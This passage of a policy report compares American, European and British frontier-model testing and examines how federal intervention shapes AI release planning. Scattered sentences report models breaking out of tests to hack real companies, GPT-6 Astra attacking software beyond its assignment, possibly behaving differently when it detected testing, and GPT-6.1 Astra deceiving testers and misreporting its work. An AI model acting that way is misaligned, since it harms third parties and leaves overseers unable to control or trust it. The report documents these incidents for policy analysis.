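Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A bill that Trump opposes would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat supported it.

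A bill on audits and incident reports has a better chance of passing than one requiring government permission before release. It could attract Republicans who already support the FRONTIER Act, and the September accord left open the option of turning its steps into law. Preemption will be harder to settle. Trump officials have sought it, many state lawmakers oppose it, and Democrats will fully control six more state governments.

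## How the European Union and the United Kingdom test models

The European Union already has a law that puts the same binding duties on every company offering a powerful general-purpose model there, while Congress is still debating one. Britain has no such law and relies on one government institute, which tests models by agreement with developers and publishes results for named models.

### What European law asks of developers

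The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The Act places further duties on developers of the most capable models because it treats these models as a "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. As adopted in 2024, it presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and the FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Officials may therefore hear about a model months before its launch, though the notification doesn't establish what the model can do.

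The developer must test its own model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must then reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear harm, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This range is much broader than the American framework's cyber threshold, but a developer can measure a model's hacking ability far more precisely than its effect on fundamental rights.

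A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Its safety chapter commits signatories to send the Commission a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the European market. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

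### Strong powers, but no approval before release

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

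A developer that has done its own evaluation and paperwork can launch a model in the European Union without the Commission's approval, although the Commission can evaluate models before release, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office's evaluations are mainly for investigations, where it can use them if a company's documents leave questions open, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

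The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and that a company can't avoid the Act by calling a product a "beta". The exemption is awkward after a summer in which models broke into other companies' systems during tests. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which he thought had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to legal disputes.

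The Commission has less capacity to test models than its powers suggest. In September it was still building its own secure test environments. It can consult a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, but these advisers cannot replace staff who can run a week-long cyber test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

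### The first four months of enforcement

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their summer break-ins before making them public. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August.

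One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks. This is decent evidence that a common law has the advantage of letting officials question companies that would never have volunteered. But many of these companies faced questions about copyright paperwork, so the number is little evidence of how well the EU examines dangerous capabilities.

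The Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in October. In November it sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

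There is no public sign that any of this has delayed a launch in Europe, or that the Commission has restricted a model. A company may have quietly postponed a European release to finish its paperwork, but outsiders would struggle to detect that. The best-documented interruption for European users in 2026 occurred when the US Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide.

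The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that companies shouldn't put a system on the market if they consider it very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also warned that competition could push companies to release products they hadn't tested enough. Under the Act, though, the company first decides whether to release a system, and the Commission can step in afterwards.

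### Britain's testing institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science department and has tested frontier models since November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and that only legislation could change that. The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It had introduced no bill by December 2025, according to a LabourList opinion piece, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The institute still depended on developers' goodwill in November 2026.

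The institute works much like CAISI, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that it doesn't approve or ban models. But the British institute has six to eight times CAISI's reported budget, and it has kept publishing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit it with recruiting good technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Other national institutes, including in the United States, use its open-source testing software, Inspect, so governments can share testing methods without adopting the same law.

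### Two simulated networks

One of the institute's main cyber tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours for it. The steps fall into nine milestones, so testers can measure partial progress, and a model can use up to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) per attempt, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

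AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Under a pass-or-fail score, Opus 4.6 would have looked no better than a model that completed no steps, and officials would have had less warning that a model might soon finish.

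The simulated network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. It then built a harder test, Zero Energy, with an American security company. Its network had stronger protections and no planted route for an attacker. Building it took five months, and the institute expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

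The institute published the results on 1 December. The table combines them with those for The Last Ones.

| Test | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
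| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the figures for the later Mythos version and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card, the source for Sol's 7 of 10, gives GPT-5.5 only 2 of 10. A difference of one success in ten attempts means very little. The change in Mythos Preview matters more, because Anthropic had updated the model without announcing a new one. An institute that tested the model only once would have missed the improvement.

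The Zero Energy results, which appear to separate the two Astra models sharply from Sol, overstate what the Astra models could do from outside a real network. A configuration error gave them more access at the start than the testers intended, though they had no passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the testers had also turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections, and that no security team was there to respond. However, the institute thinks a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which many criminals could afford if they had a version of the model without safeguards.

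The institute also tests what models do without being asked, which the American cyber threshold leaves out. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, testers gave it security work in a simulation and checked whether it attacked software outside its assignment. Astra carried out such an attack from start to finish in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. Clearer instructions made the attacks rarer but didn't eliminate them. The institute's main doubt is that the model may have detected the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

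The institute published that result in late September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. That was too late to influence the first customers but still useful to people defending networks. After Zero Energy, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, while warning that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected company. Publishing the result let defenders act on it, and required no power to block the model.

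In August, Britain's AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). When a country concentrates its expertise in one institute, a single accident can interrupt much of its testing.

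### Seventeen days without assured access

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

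An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, and that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners got access. That is a reasonable justification for a delay of a few weeks, but the British institute had no way to object if the review took longer. Anthropic had already declined to share Mythos 5.1, saying only a set of American organisations could use it.

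Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

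European law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 either. The Commission's powers over a model depend largely on the developer offering it in Europe, and Anthropic had kept this one in the United States.

### How much of this applies to the United States

The European Union's experience suggests that common duties reach more companies. Britain's experience suggests that a well-funded institute can do serious testing without legal powers, as long as developers cooperate. Neither shows what would happen if the United States adopted the same system.

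The leading developers are mostly American, so the US government has far more leverage over them than the European Union or the United Kingdom does. A company that dislikes European rules can launch elsewhere first, but it can hardly abandon its home market. An American testing law would therefore be harder to avoid, and a badly designed one would do more damage. The federal government can also use its intelligence agencies, military contracts and export controls to influence developers, with or without a testing law.

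Regulators also face different political pressures. European officials who fine an American company risk a dispute with Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. An American regulator would instead face lobbying from the companies at home. Britain has fewer large developers to protect, which may make it easier to publish bad news. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, whereas American officials had told CAISI in June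 to stop publishing its assessments.

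## How changing federal policy affects release planning

A company that plans to launch a frontier model in the United States has to leave time for CAISI's testers, the NSA's review window and the joint choice of trusted partners. Officials may also step in without warning, as they did twice in June 2026. How much an intervention disrupts a launch depends largely on when it comes.

### A launch calendar

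A typical launch has six stages, which often overlap. First, the developer freezes the model, or stops changing its weights, so that every tester examines the same version.

| Stage | Where a federal instrument can enter | What becomes costly to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Model frozen | The developer can ask whether the June order covers the model | The frozen version, since more training means repeating tests |
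| Internal tests | The accord's controls and auditors; requests to report incidents | Research and software that employees have built with the model |
| Outside tests | CAISI's agreement; the NSA's window of up to 30 days | Testing time, which evaluators may not be able to offer again soon |
| Partner preview | Officials help choose partners, or ask for a smaller group | Access that partners have started to rely on |
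| Public release | An export-control letter | The announced date, customers' work and, for open weights, the release itself |
| Wider sale | Export controls; a supply chain designation; federal purchasing decisions | Long contracts and resale through cloud companies |

Export controls can come at any stage. The June letter to Anthropic covered its foreign employees, so a similar letter could interrupt work on a model that no customer has seen.

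Changes generally get more expensive further down the table. Before a company announces a release date, a two-week delay mostly costs it two weeks of sales. After the release, a shutdown also breaks customers' software, and other companies may be selling the model too. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, offers it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and won't retire it before 9 November 2027. An order like the one in June would disrupt customers of all four companies and put the 2027 date in doubt.

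Officials would do best to object early in a model's development, but they learn the most from testing it when it is nearly finished. A model tested earlier may still gain capabilities in its last weeks of training, and its safeguards may not exist yet. If testers wait for the final version, fixing a serious problem may require more training and then another round of tests.

Developers also have to arrange outside tests without knowing all the rules. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the administration's testing framework a de facto licensing system and notes that its text is unpublished, which leaves unclear whether developers may share models with foreign governments. A company that wants Britain's institute to test a model before launch therefore can't be sure the framework allows it.

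### Documented changes and legal advice

There is much more advice about preparing for federal intervention than evidence of what developers have changed.

Early briefings of federal officials are fairly well documented. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its limited launch and later submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. CAISI had been testing unreleased models since 2024, so early access isn't new, but companies now have more offices to brief. They may also have to brief them at short notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the export-control order to argue against it.

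Staged access is also well documented, but it's harder to attribute to the government. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to business customers through a security product. Anthropic had already separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in roughly this way before Commerce intervened. The order may have made Anthropic stricter about who qualifies, but no public comparison exists of its criteria before and after June.

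The best evidence of a change connected to federal policy comes from OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, these firms can get source code, training data and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward). Goodfire will analyse models during training, so some of the outside work will start before OpenAI stops changing the model.

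OpenAI said that these efforts "also support" its commitments under the White House Accord. The accord probably reinforced a plan that OpenAI already had, since Sam Altman had pledged to admit embedded evaluators more than two weeks earlier. ITPro read too much into the word "also" when it took the statement as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act.

Nationality checks appear mostly in legal advice. After the June order, National Law Review told companies to identify which users were foreign nationals and whether those users could reach the restricted models indirectly, for example through a coding tool. It also advised them to record when they cut off access and which substitute they used, which would help them answer an investigator's questions.

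They wouldn't solve the developer's problem. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, a summary of Anthropic's filing for its share offering, notes that the company verifies customers differently depending on the access channel. If the government issued another order based on nationality, Anthropic might well have to turn the model off for everyone again.

Companies also need to prepare their fallback models. The National Law Review advised them to check their promises to customers, data-handling rules, validation procedures and industry-specific regulations before switching. A hospital that had spent months validating Fable 5 for summarising patient records, for instance, might not be able to move to Opus 4.8 overnight. It could validate both models in advance, but it would be paying to test one it might never need.

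Contracts could settle who bears these costs. A developer might want a clause that excuses it from keeping a model available as promised when the government intervenes, while a customer might want a refund or help moving to another model. There is little public evidence that developers have rewritten their standard terms since June.

The effect on investor disclosures is much clearer. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the June restrictions and warns that similar actions could follow. The company says such actions could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), it also warns that future orders or laws could require technical access controls and limit which models it deploys.

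Prospectuses are slightly awkward evidence because investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so lawyers tend to list nearly everything. Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90 pages of risk factors, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing is good evidence that Anthropic considers federal intervention a material business risk, but it doesn't show that the company has moved a launch date because of it.

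After the June order, the law firm Ropes & Gray predicted that the voluntary framework could become a de facto "standard of care", meaning the level of caution expected of a reasonable company. If courts adopted that standard, a developer that skipped the review could struggle to defend itself after its model caused harm. This is plausible but untested. The firm also advised developers to examine the terms on confidentiality and intellectual property before opting in, which is hard to do without seeing the framework.

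### Delays the companies chose themselves

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its stated reasons were about the model's behavior, not government policy, although it signed the White House Accord the next day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back.

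Neither Rai nor Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions a federal request or a failed federal test. OpenAI was under other pressures. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue agents was due that week. These pressures may have made its executives more cautious, but the test results are enough to explain why OpenAI shelved the model, so the decision shouldn't count as an effect of changing federal policy.

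OpenAI kept the underlying model for more training and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In a document published the next day, the company described its decision on GPT-6.1 as a postponement to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If GPT-6.2 was in effect the replacement, OpenAI's own standards delayed the launch by 17 to 47 days, depending on which day in October it had planned to launch. The government's request in June had delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days.

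Anthropic also chose to delay its next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the postponement as a release delay, but Dario Amodei's post on X, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reproduces, refers to pretraining. The difference matters for planning because a pretraining delay comes before the launch calendar starts and doesn't hold back a finished model.

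Anthropic also held back finished models. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough. It had also restricted its own employees' use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the pretraining delay.

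Both companies have reasons to stress that they acted voluntarily. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that their leaders cited the pauses on 30 November while calling for tighter rules. A company looks more responsible if nobody had to ask it to wait, and Amodei openly hoped that Anthropic's example would influence its competitors. Still, the companies gave specific technical reasons, and the reports on these delays don't describe officials asking for them.

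### Thresholds and internal use

Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model exceeds the NSA's classified threshold. A company might set aside a month for a review it doesn't need, or announce a release date and then learn that its model is covered.

A secret threshold is harder to game than a public one. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is public, so a developer could plan a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and avoid the bill's duties. It couldn't aim as precisely for just below a secret cyber score. But the June order lets developers ask about models still under development, so a company could learn roughly where the threshold lies by asking about several versions.

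A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could leave material on hacking out of the training data. This might be a good outcome, since a model that really can't break into networks has less need of a cyber review, but it would probably also make the model worse at finding flaws for defenders to fix. The worrying case is a model that does badly on the government's test but well for users who prompt it differently. Testers can reduce this risk by trying many prompting methods and giving the model a little extra training on similar tasks, but both use up some of the 30 days.

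Because open-weight models are reportedly exempt, a company could avoid the review by publishing the weights. It would give up control of the model and probably much of the revenue, so few companies would do this just to save a month. Some companies might want their models to exceed the threshold, because official designation would be strong advertising and trusted partners might pay well for a model their competitors can't get.

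Developers could also keep a model for their own use. A review before release makes customers wait, but the company's staff can keep using the model to write software, run experiments and help build its successor. A longer review therefore reduces sales but barely slows research, and it widens the gap between what the company has and what the public can see. The company still has to pay for its computers during the wait, which limits how long it can afford to hold the model back.

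By November, OpenAI and Anthropic were already debating whether to restrict future frontier models to their laboratories or stop training more advanced ones, according to an Axios report relayed by Exame. The report was based on more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions. Neither company had made a general decision. Employees were mainly worried that the models were becoming harder to control, and the report doesn't suggest that anyone wanted to avoid federal review.

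An opinion piece in Observer argues for slowing deployment while research continues at full speed, and compares AI models to experimental drugs that stay in the lab until regulators approve them. The comparison works well for misuse by customers, but less well for systems that can act on their own, such as the OpenAI agents that left the lab and broke into another company in July. Anthropic similarly told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't eliminate the risks.

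*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation that would apply some of the delay to internal use. According to Common Dreams, companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop an even more advanced one. Anthropic plans to experiment with a two-week version of this wait. Under such a rule, a company would gain much less research time by holding a model back from customers. The rule would be hard to enforce because an outsider can't easily tell whether an engineer used the new model or an older one. Evaluators with employee-like access, which Amodei also proposes, could help.

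### What a predictable wait is worth

A hypothetical example helps separate the effects of waiting from those of surprise. Suppose a launch under ad hoc policy has a 25% chance of an 18-day shutdown, a 25% chance of a 13-day restriction, and otherwise no loss. The durations match the June cases, but the probabilities are made up. The expected loss is 0.25 × 18 + 0.25 × 13 = 7.75 days.

Now suppose the government replaces this with a guaranteed 30-day wait that prevents every later interruption. Counting only days, the developer is much worse off. The wait is better only if an unplanned lost day costs more than 30 ÷ 7.75, or about 3.9, times as much as a planned one. If a planned day costs $10 million in postponed sales, an unplanned one would have to cost nearly $39 million in postponed sales, refunds, emergency engineering work and customers who leave for good.

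The answer changes a lot if the review runs alongside the developer's internal tests and adds only 10 days. It also depends on whether the review prevents later surprises. Anthropic had shown Fable 5 to officials before its release and still lost 18 days, so the second and fourth rows of the table assume that review prevents only half of the expected loss.

| Days the review adds | Share of unplanned loss it prevents | An unplanned day must cost more than |
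|---|---|---|
| 30 | All | 3.9 planned days |
| 30 | Half | 7.7 planned days |
| 10 | All | 1.3 planned days |
| 10 | Half | 2.6 planned days |

The example counts a restricted day as a full lost day, even though some customers can still use the model. If a restricted day counts as half a shutdown day, the ratios for a fully effective review rise to about 4.9 and 1.6. A 30-day wait could still suit a developer whose customers run hospitals or payment systems on its model, because an unexpected shutdown would be extremely expensive for them. A company that mostly sells a chat service to individuals would probably prefer to skip the wait and risk a shutdown.

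Thirty days is also a long time in this market. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched flagship models between 9 and 18 November, so if only Anthropic had had to wait 30 days, it would have launched last instead of first.

If every developer waited equally long, the order of launches would stay the same and customers would get each model a month later. A voluntary scheme can't guarantee equal waits, and even a binding American law wouldn't apply to models that Chinese developers offer only outside the United States. Launch order matters less to customers who don't switch models with every release.

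Predictability and speed are therefore different benefits. A fixed 90-day review would be predictable but slow, while the ad hoc policy in the example takes fewer days on average but leaves a company without a date to put in a contract. A 10-day review with published criteria and a firm deadline could be both fairly predictable and fairly fast, if testers could do the work in that time.

Developers can plan a release around a deadline only if it is still in force at launch. Anthropic's next model is due to start pretraining in January 2027, the month Democrats take control of Congress, and will be released under whatever rules apply when it is ready. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, so developers can't yet be sure which committee will write the next rules.

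## Bilateral agreements and a single framework compared

The table places the main cases on the five choices that any testing system involves.

| Case | Participation | Terms | Criteria | Who decides | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, 2023–25 | Binding | The same above a computing threshold | Public | The developer; Commerce only collected reports | Executive order, using the Defense Production Act |
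| CAISI's agreements | Voluntary | Negotiated one by one | Unpublished | The developer, after CAISI's tests | Memoranda |
| June 2026 framework | Voluntary | One process for all | Secret | The NSA on coverage; the developer on release | Executive order |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding | One company | None published | The commerce secretary | Export-control law, of disputed reach |
| GPT-5.6 preview | By request | One company | None published | Unclear; several offices took part | None stated |
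| White House Accord | Voluntary | Same wording, but each company writes its own controls | Text public, standards still to come | The company and its board | Signed promise |
| FRONTIER Act | Binding | The same within each size class | Public | Licensed verifiers on precautions; Commerce in an emergency | Statute, if enacted |
| EU AI Act | Binding | The same above a computing threshold | Public | The developer first, the Commission afterwards | Statute |
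| British institute | Voluntary | Agreed with each developer | Many methods and results public | The developer, after the institute's tests | No testing statute |

Britain tests models under separate agreements with developers and publishes a lot, while the June framework is the same for all developers but secret. Many arguments about unification are therefore really about publication or legal force, which a government can decide separately from whether to adopt a single framework.

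### Coverage of developers

A binding common rule applies even to companies that would rather not take part. Meta was apparently still negotiating with the Commerce Department more than two years after the first agreements, whereas the European Commission was questioning over 30 companies within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers.

Defenders of bilateral agreements can answer that so few companies build frontier models that agreements with five of them cover most of the danger, and that questionnaires about copyright paperwork cover very little of it. This is a good answer as long as only those five companies build the dangerous models. A sixth company that caught up would have no duty to tell American officials, though it would have to notify the European Commission if it planned to sell in Europe.

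A common framework can also leave a lot out. The June framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, and its cyber threshold would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology, a risk that CAISI's agreements cover. Other drafters would choose different risks to test for. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 among the bills that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Tests for discrimination have little in common with tests for hacking, so Congress could pass a single national testing law and still leave most national security risks to voluntary agreements.

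### Equal treatment

The best case for equal terms comes from the events of June 2026. Commerce cut off foreign access to Fable 5 while GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said had the same weaknesses, stayed on sale. Two weeks later, OpenAI received a request instead of an order. A requirement to apply one published standard would at least have made officials test both companies' models against it.

The argument for different terms is that models carry different risks. Terms strict enough for an open-weight model would probably be too strict for one that stays on its developer's servers. A common rule can account for this by setting different terms for each category, as the FRONTIER Act does with company size, while giving companies in the same category the same terms.

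Identical wording doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, since each signatory of the White House Accord writes its own controls.

### Does unification bring consistency?

A single threshold treats all developers the same, even when it is wrong. Suppose five developers each have a model too dangerous for general release, and any threshold officials set has a 20% chance of being too lax to catch such models.

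With one common threshold, there is a 20% chance that all five models pass and an 80% chance that none do. With five thresholds set independently, the chance that all five pass is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, but the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. On average, one model passes in both cases.

Which approach is better depends on how the harm arises. A criminal who wants help with an attack needs only one capable model and can use whichever one got through testing, so the common threshold is much safer against that danger. If each model does its own damage, for example because its agents sometimes break into other companies' systems, the expected damage is the same under both approaches, but the common threshold concentrates it in one very bad outcome.

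The example favors bilateral agreements because it assumes that errors in the five thresholds are independent. CAISI does the testing under all five agreements, presumably with many of the same staff and tests, so a blind spot at CAISI would affect every developer. Independence comes from having several testers, which a government could have under either system. The British institute and the company Irregular, for instance, came to noticeably different views of how far GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking had improved on GPT-5.5's. Such a disagreement is useful because it gives officials a reason to look again.

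Errors are quite likely. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluations often fail to predict how models perform in the real world. Test results are sometimes inflated, and the test environment sometimes differs too much from real conditions.

Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the evaluation of agents, said in a November 2026 Associated Press story about CAISI's staff that older methods checked only whether an agent had, for example, booked the right flight. An agent could therefore get full marks despite making a huge mistake along the way. A national threshold based on such scores would allow careless agents from every developer to pass. A second tester, a fixed date for reviewing the threshold and a way for outsiders to report errors would all reduce this risk.

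### Do voluntary agreements secure better access?

There is decent evidence that developers cooperate more under voluntary agreements than under legal demands. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute both get models with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6. The European Commission has strong legal powers, but it spent its first months of enforcement mostly asking for documents. A legal demand can get a regulator access to a model, but it is less likely to get engineers to volunteer where the model is weakest.

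However, the comparison partly reflects the British institute's longer experience, since it has been testing models since 2023 and the Commission could enforce its rules only from August 2026. Developers can also withhold access that depends on their agreement. Anthropic declined to give Britain Mythos 5.1, and both Anthropic and OpenAI can limit what private evaluators see or stop using them, as the Associated Press notes.

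Voluntary testing also creates a selection problem. A developer that submits a model gets free expertise and some goodwill, but it gives up time and secrecy and risks a bad result. That risk is highest for the models officials most need to see. If developers can refuse without consequences, testers may get much better access to fairly safe models than to dangerous ones.

Officials can change this by attaching a consequence to refusal. Since June, American developers have known that the Commerce Department may use export controls, and the head of the bureau that runs those controls has reminded them of it. So their cooperation since then is weak evidence that they would cooperate out of goodwill alone.

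Any penalty has to fall on companies that refuse testing, not on those that are candid with testers. Anthropic showed Fable 5 to officials before launch and still lost 18 days of sales. If developers think testers' findings may end up in an export-control letter, they have a reason to show testers less. A statute could penalise companies that withhold a model and give companies that disclose a weakness a fixed period to fix it. The law would then guarantee minimum access, and developers who trusted the testers could still offer more.

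### Speed of revision

Tests go out of date quickly. For example, new models solved Britain's Zero Energy test sooner than the institute had expected. A legislature would struggle to keep up, since even lowering the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold would require an amendment. CAISI, however, can rewrite a memorandum as soon as the developer agrees.

But it needs that agreement from each developer separately, so a change that all five should adopt takes five negotiations, and the company with the most to hide can refuse. A common document can be faster. NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on incidents for everyone in October, about three months after the intrusion into Hugging Face, and the June framework took only 60 days to write.

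Rules are slow to revise mainly when Congress writes their technical details into a statute. Congress could instead put only the lasting parts in law, such as who must submit a model and how to appeal, and leave the tests to an agency. The agency might then weaken the tests under political pressure, which is a good reason to require it to publish and explain each change.

### Public accountability

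The best argument for confidential agreements is that companies may show officials more if they don't expect it to become public. The British institute's experience weakens this argument, because OpenAI still had the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra after it published awkward results about GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

A common framework makes accountability easier because outsiders need to read only one set of rules, but those rules must be public, and the June framework's are secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Officials have good reason to keep some information secret, but that hardly justifies withholding the rules on who may apply for early access.

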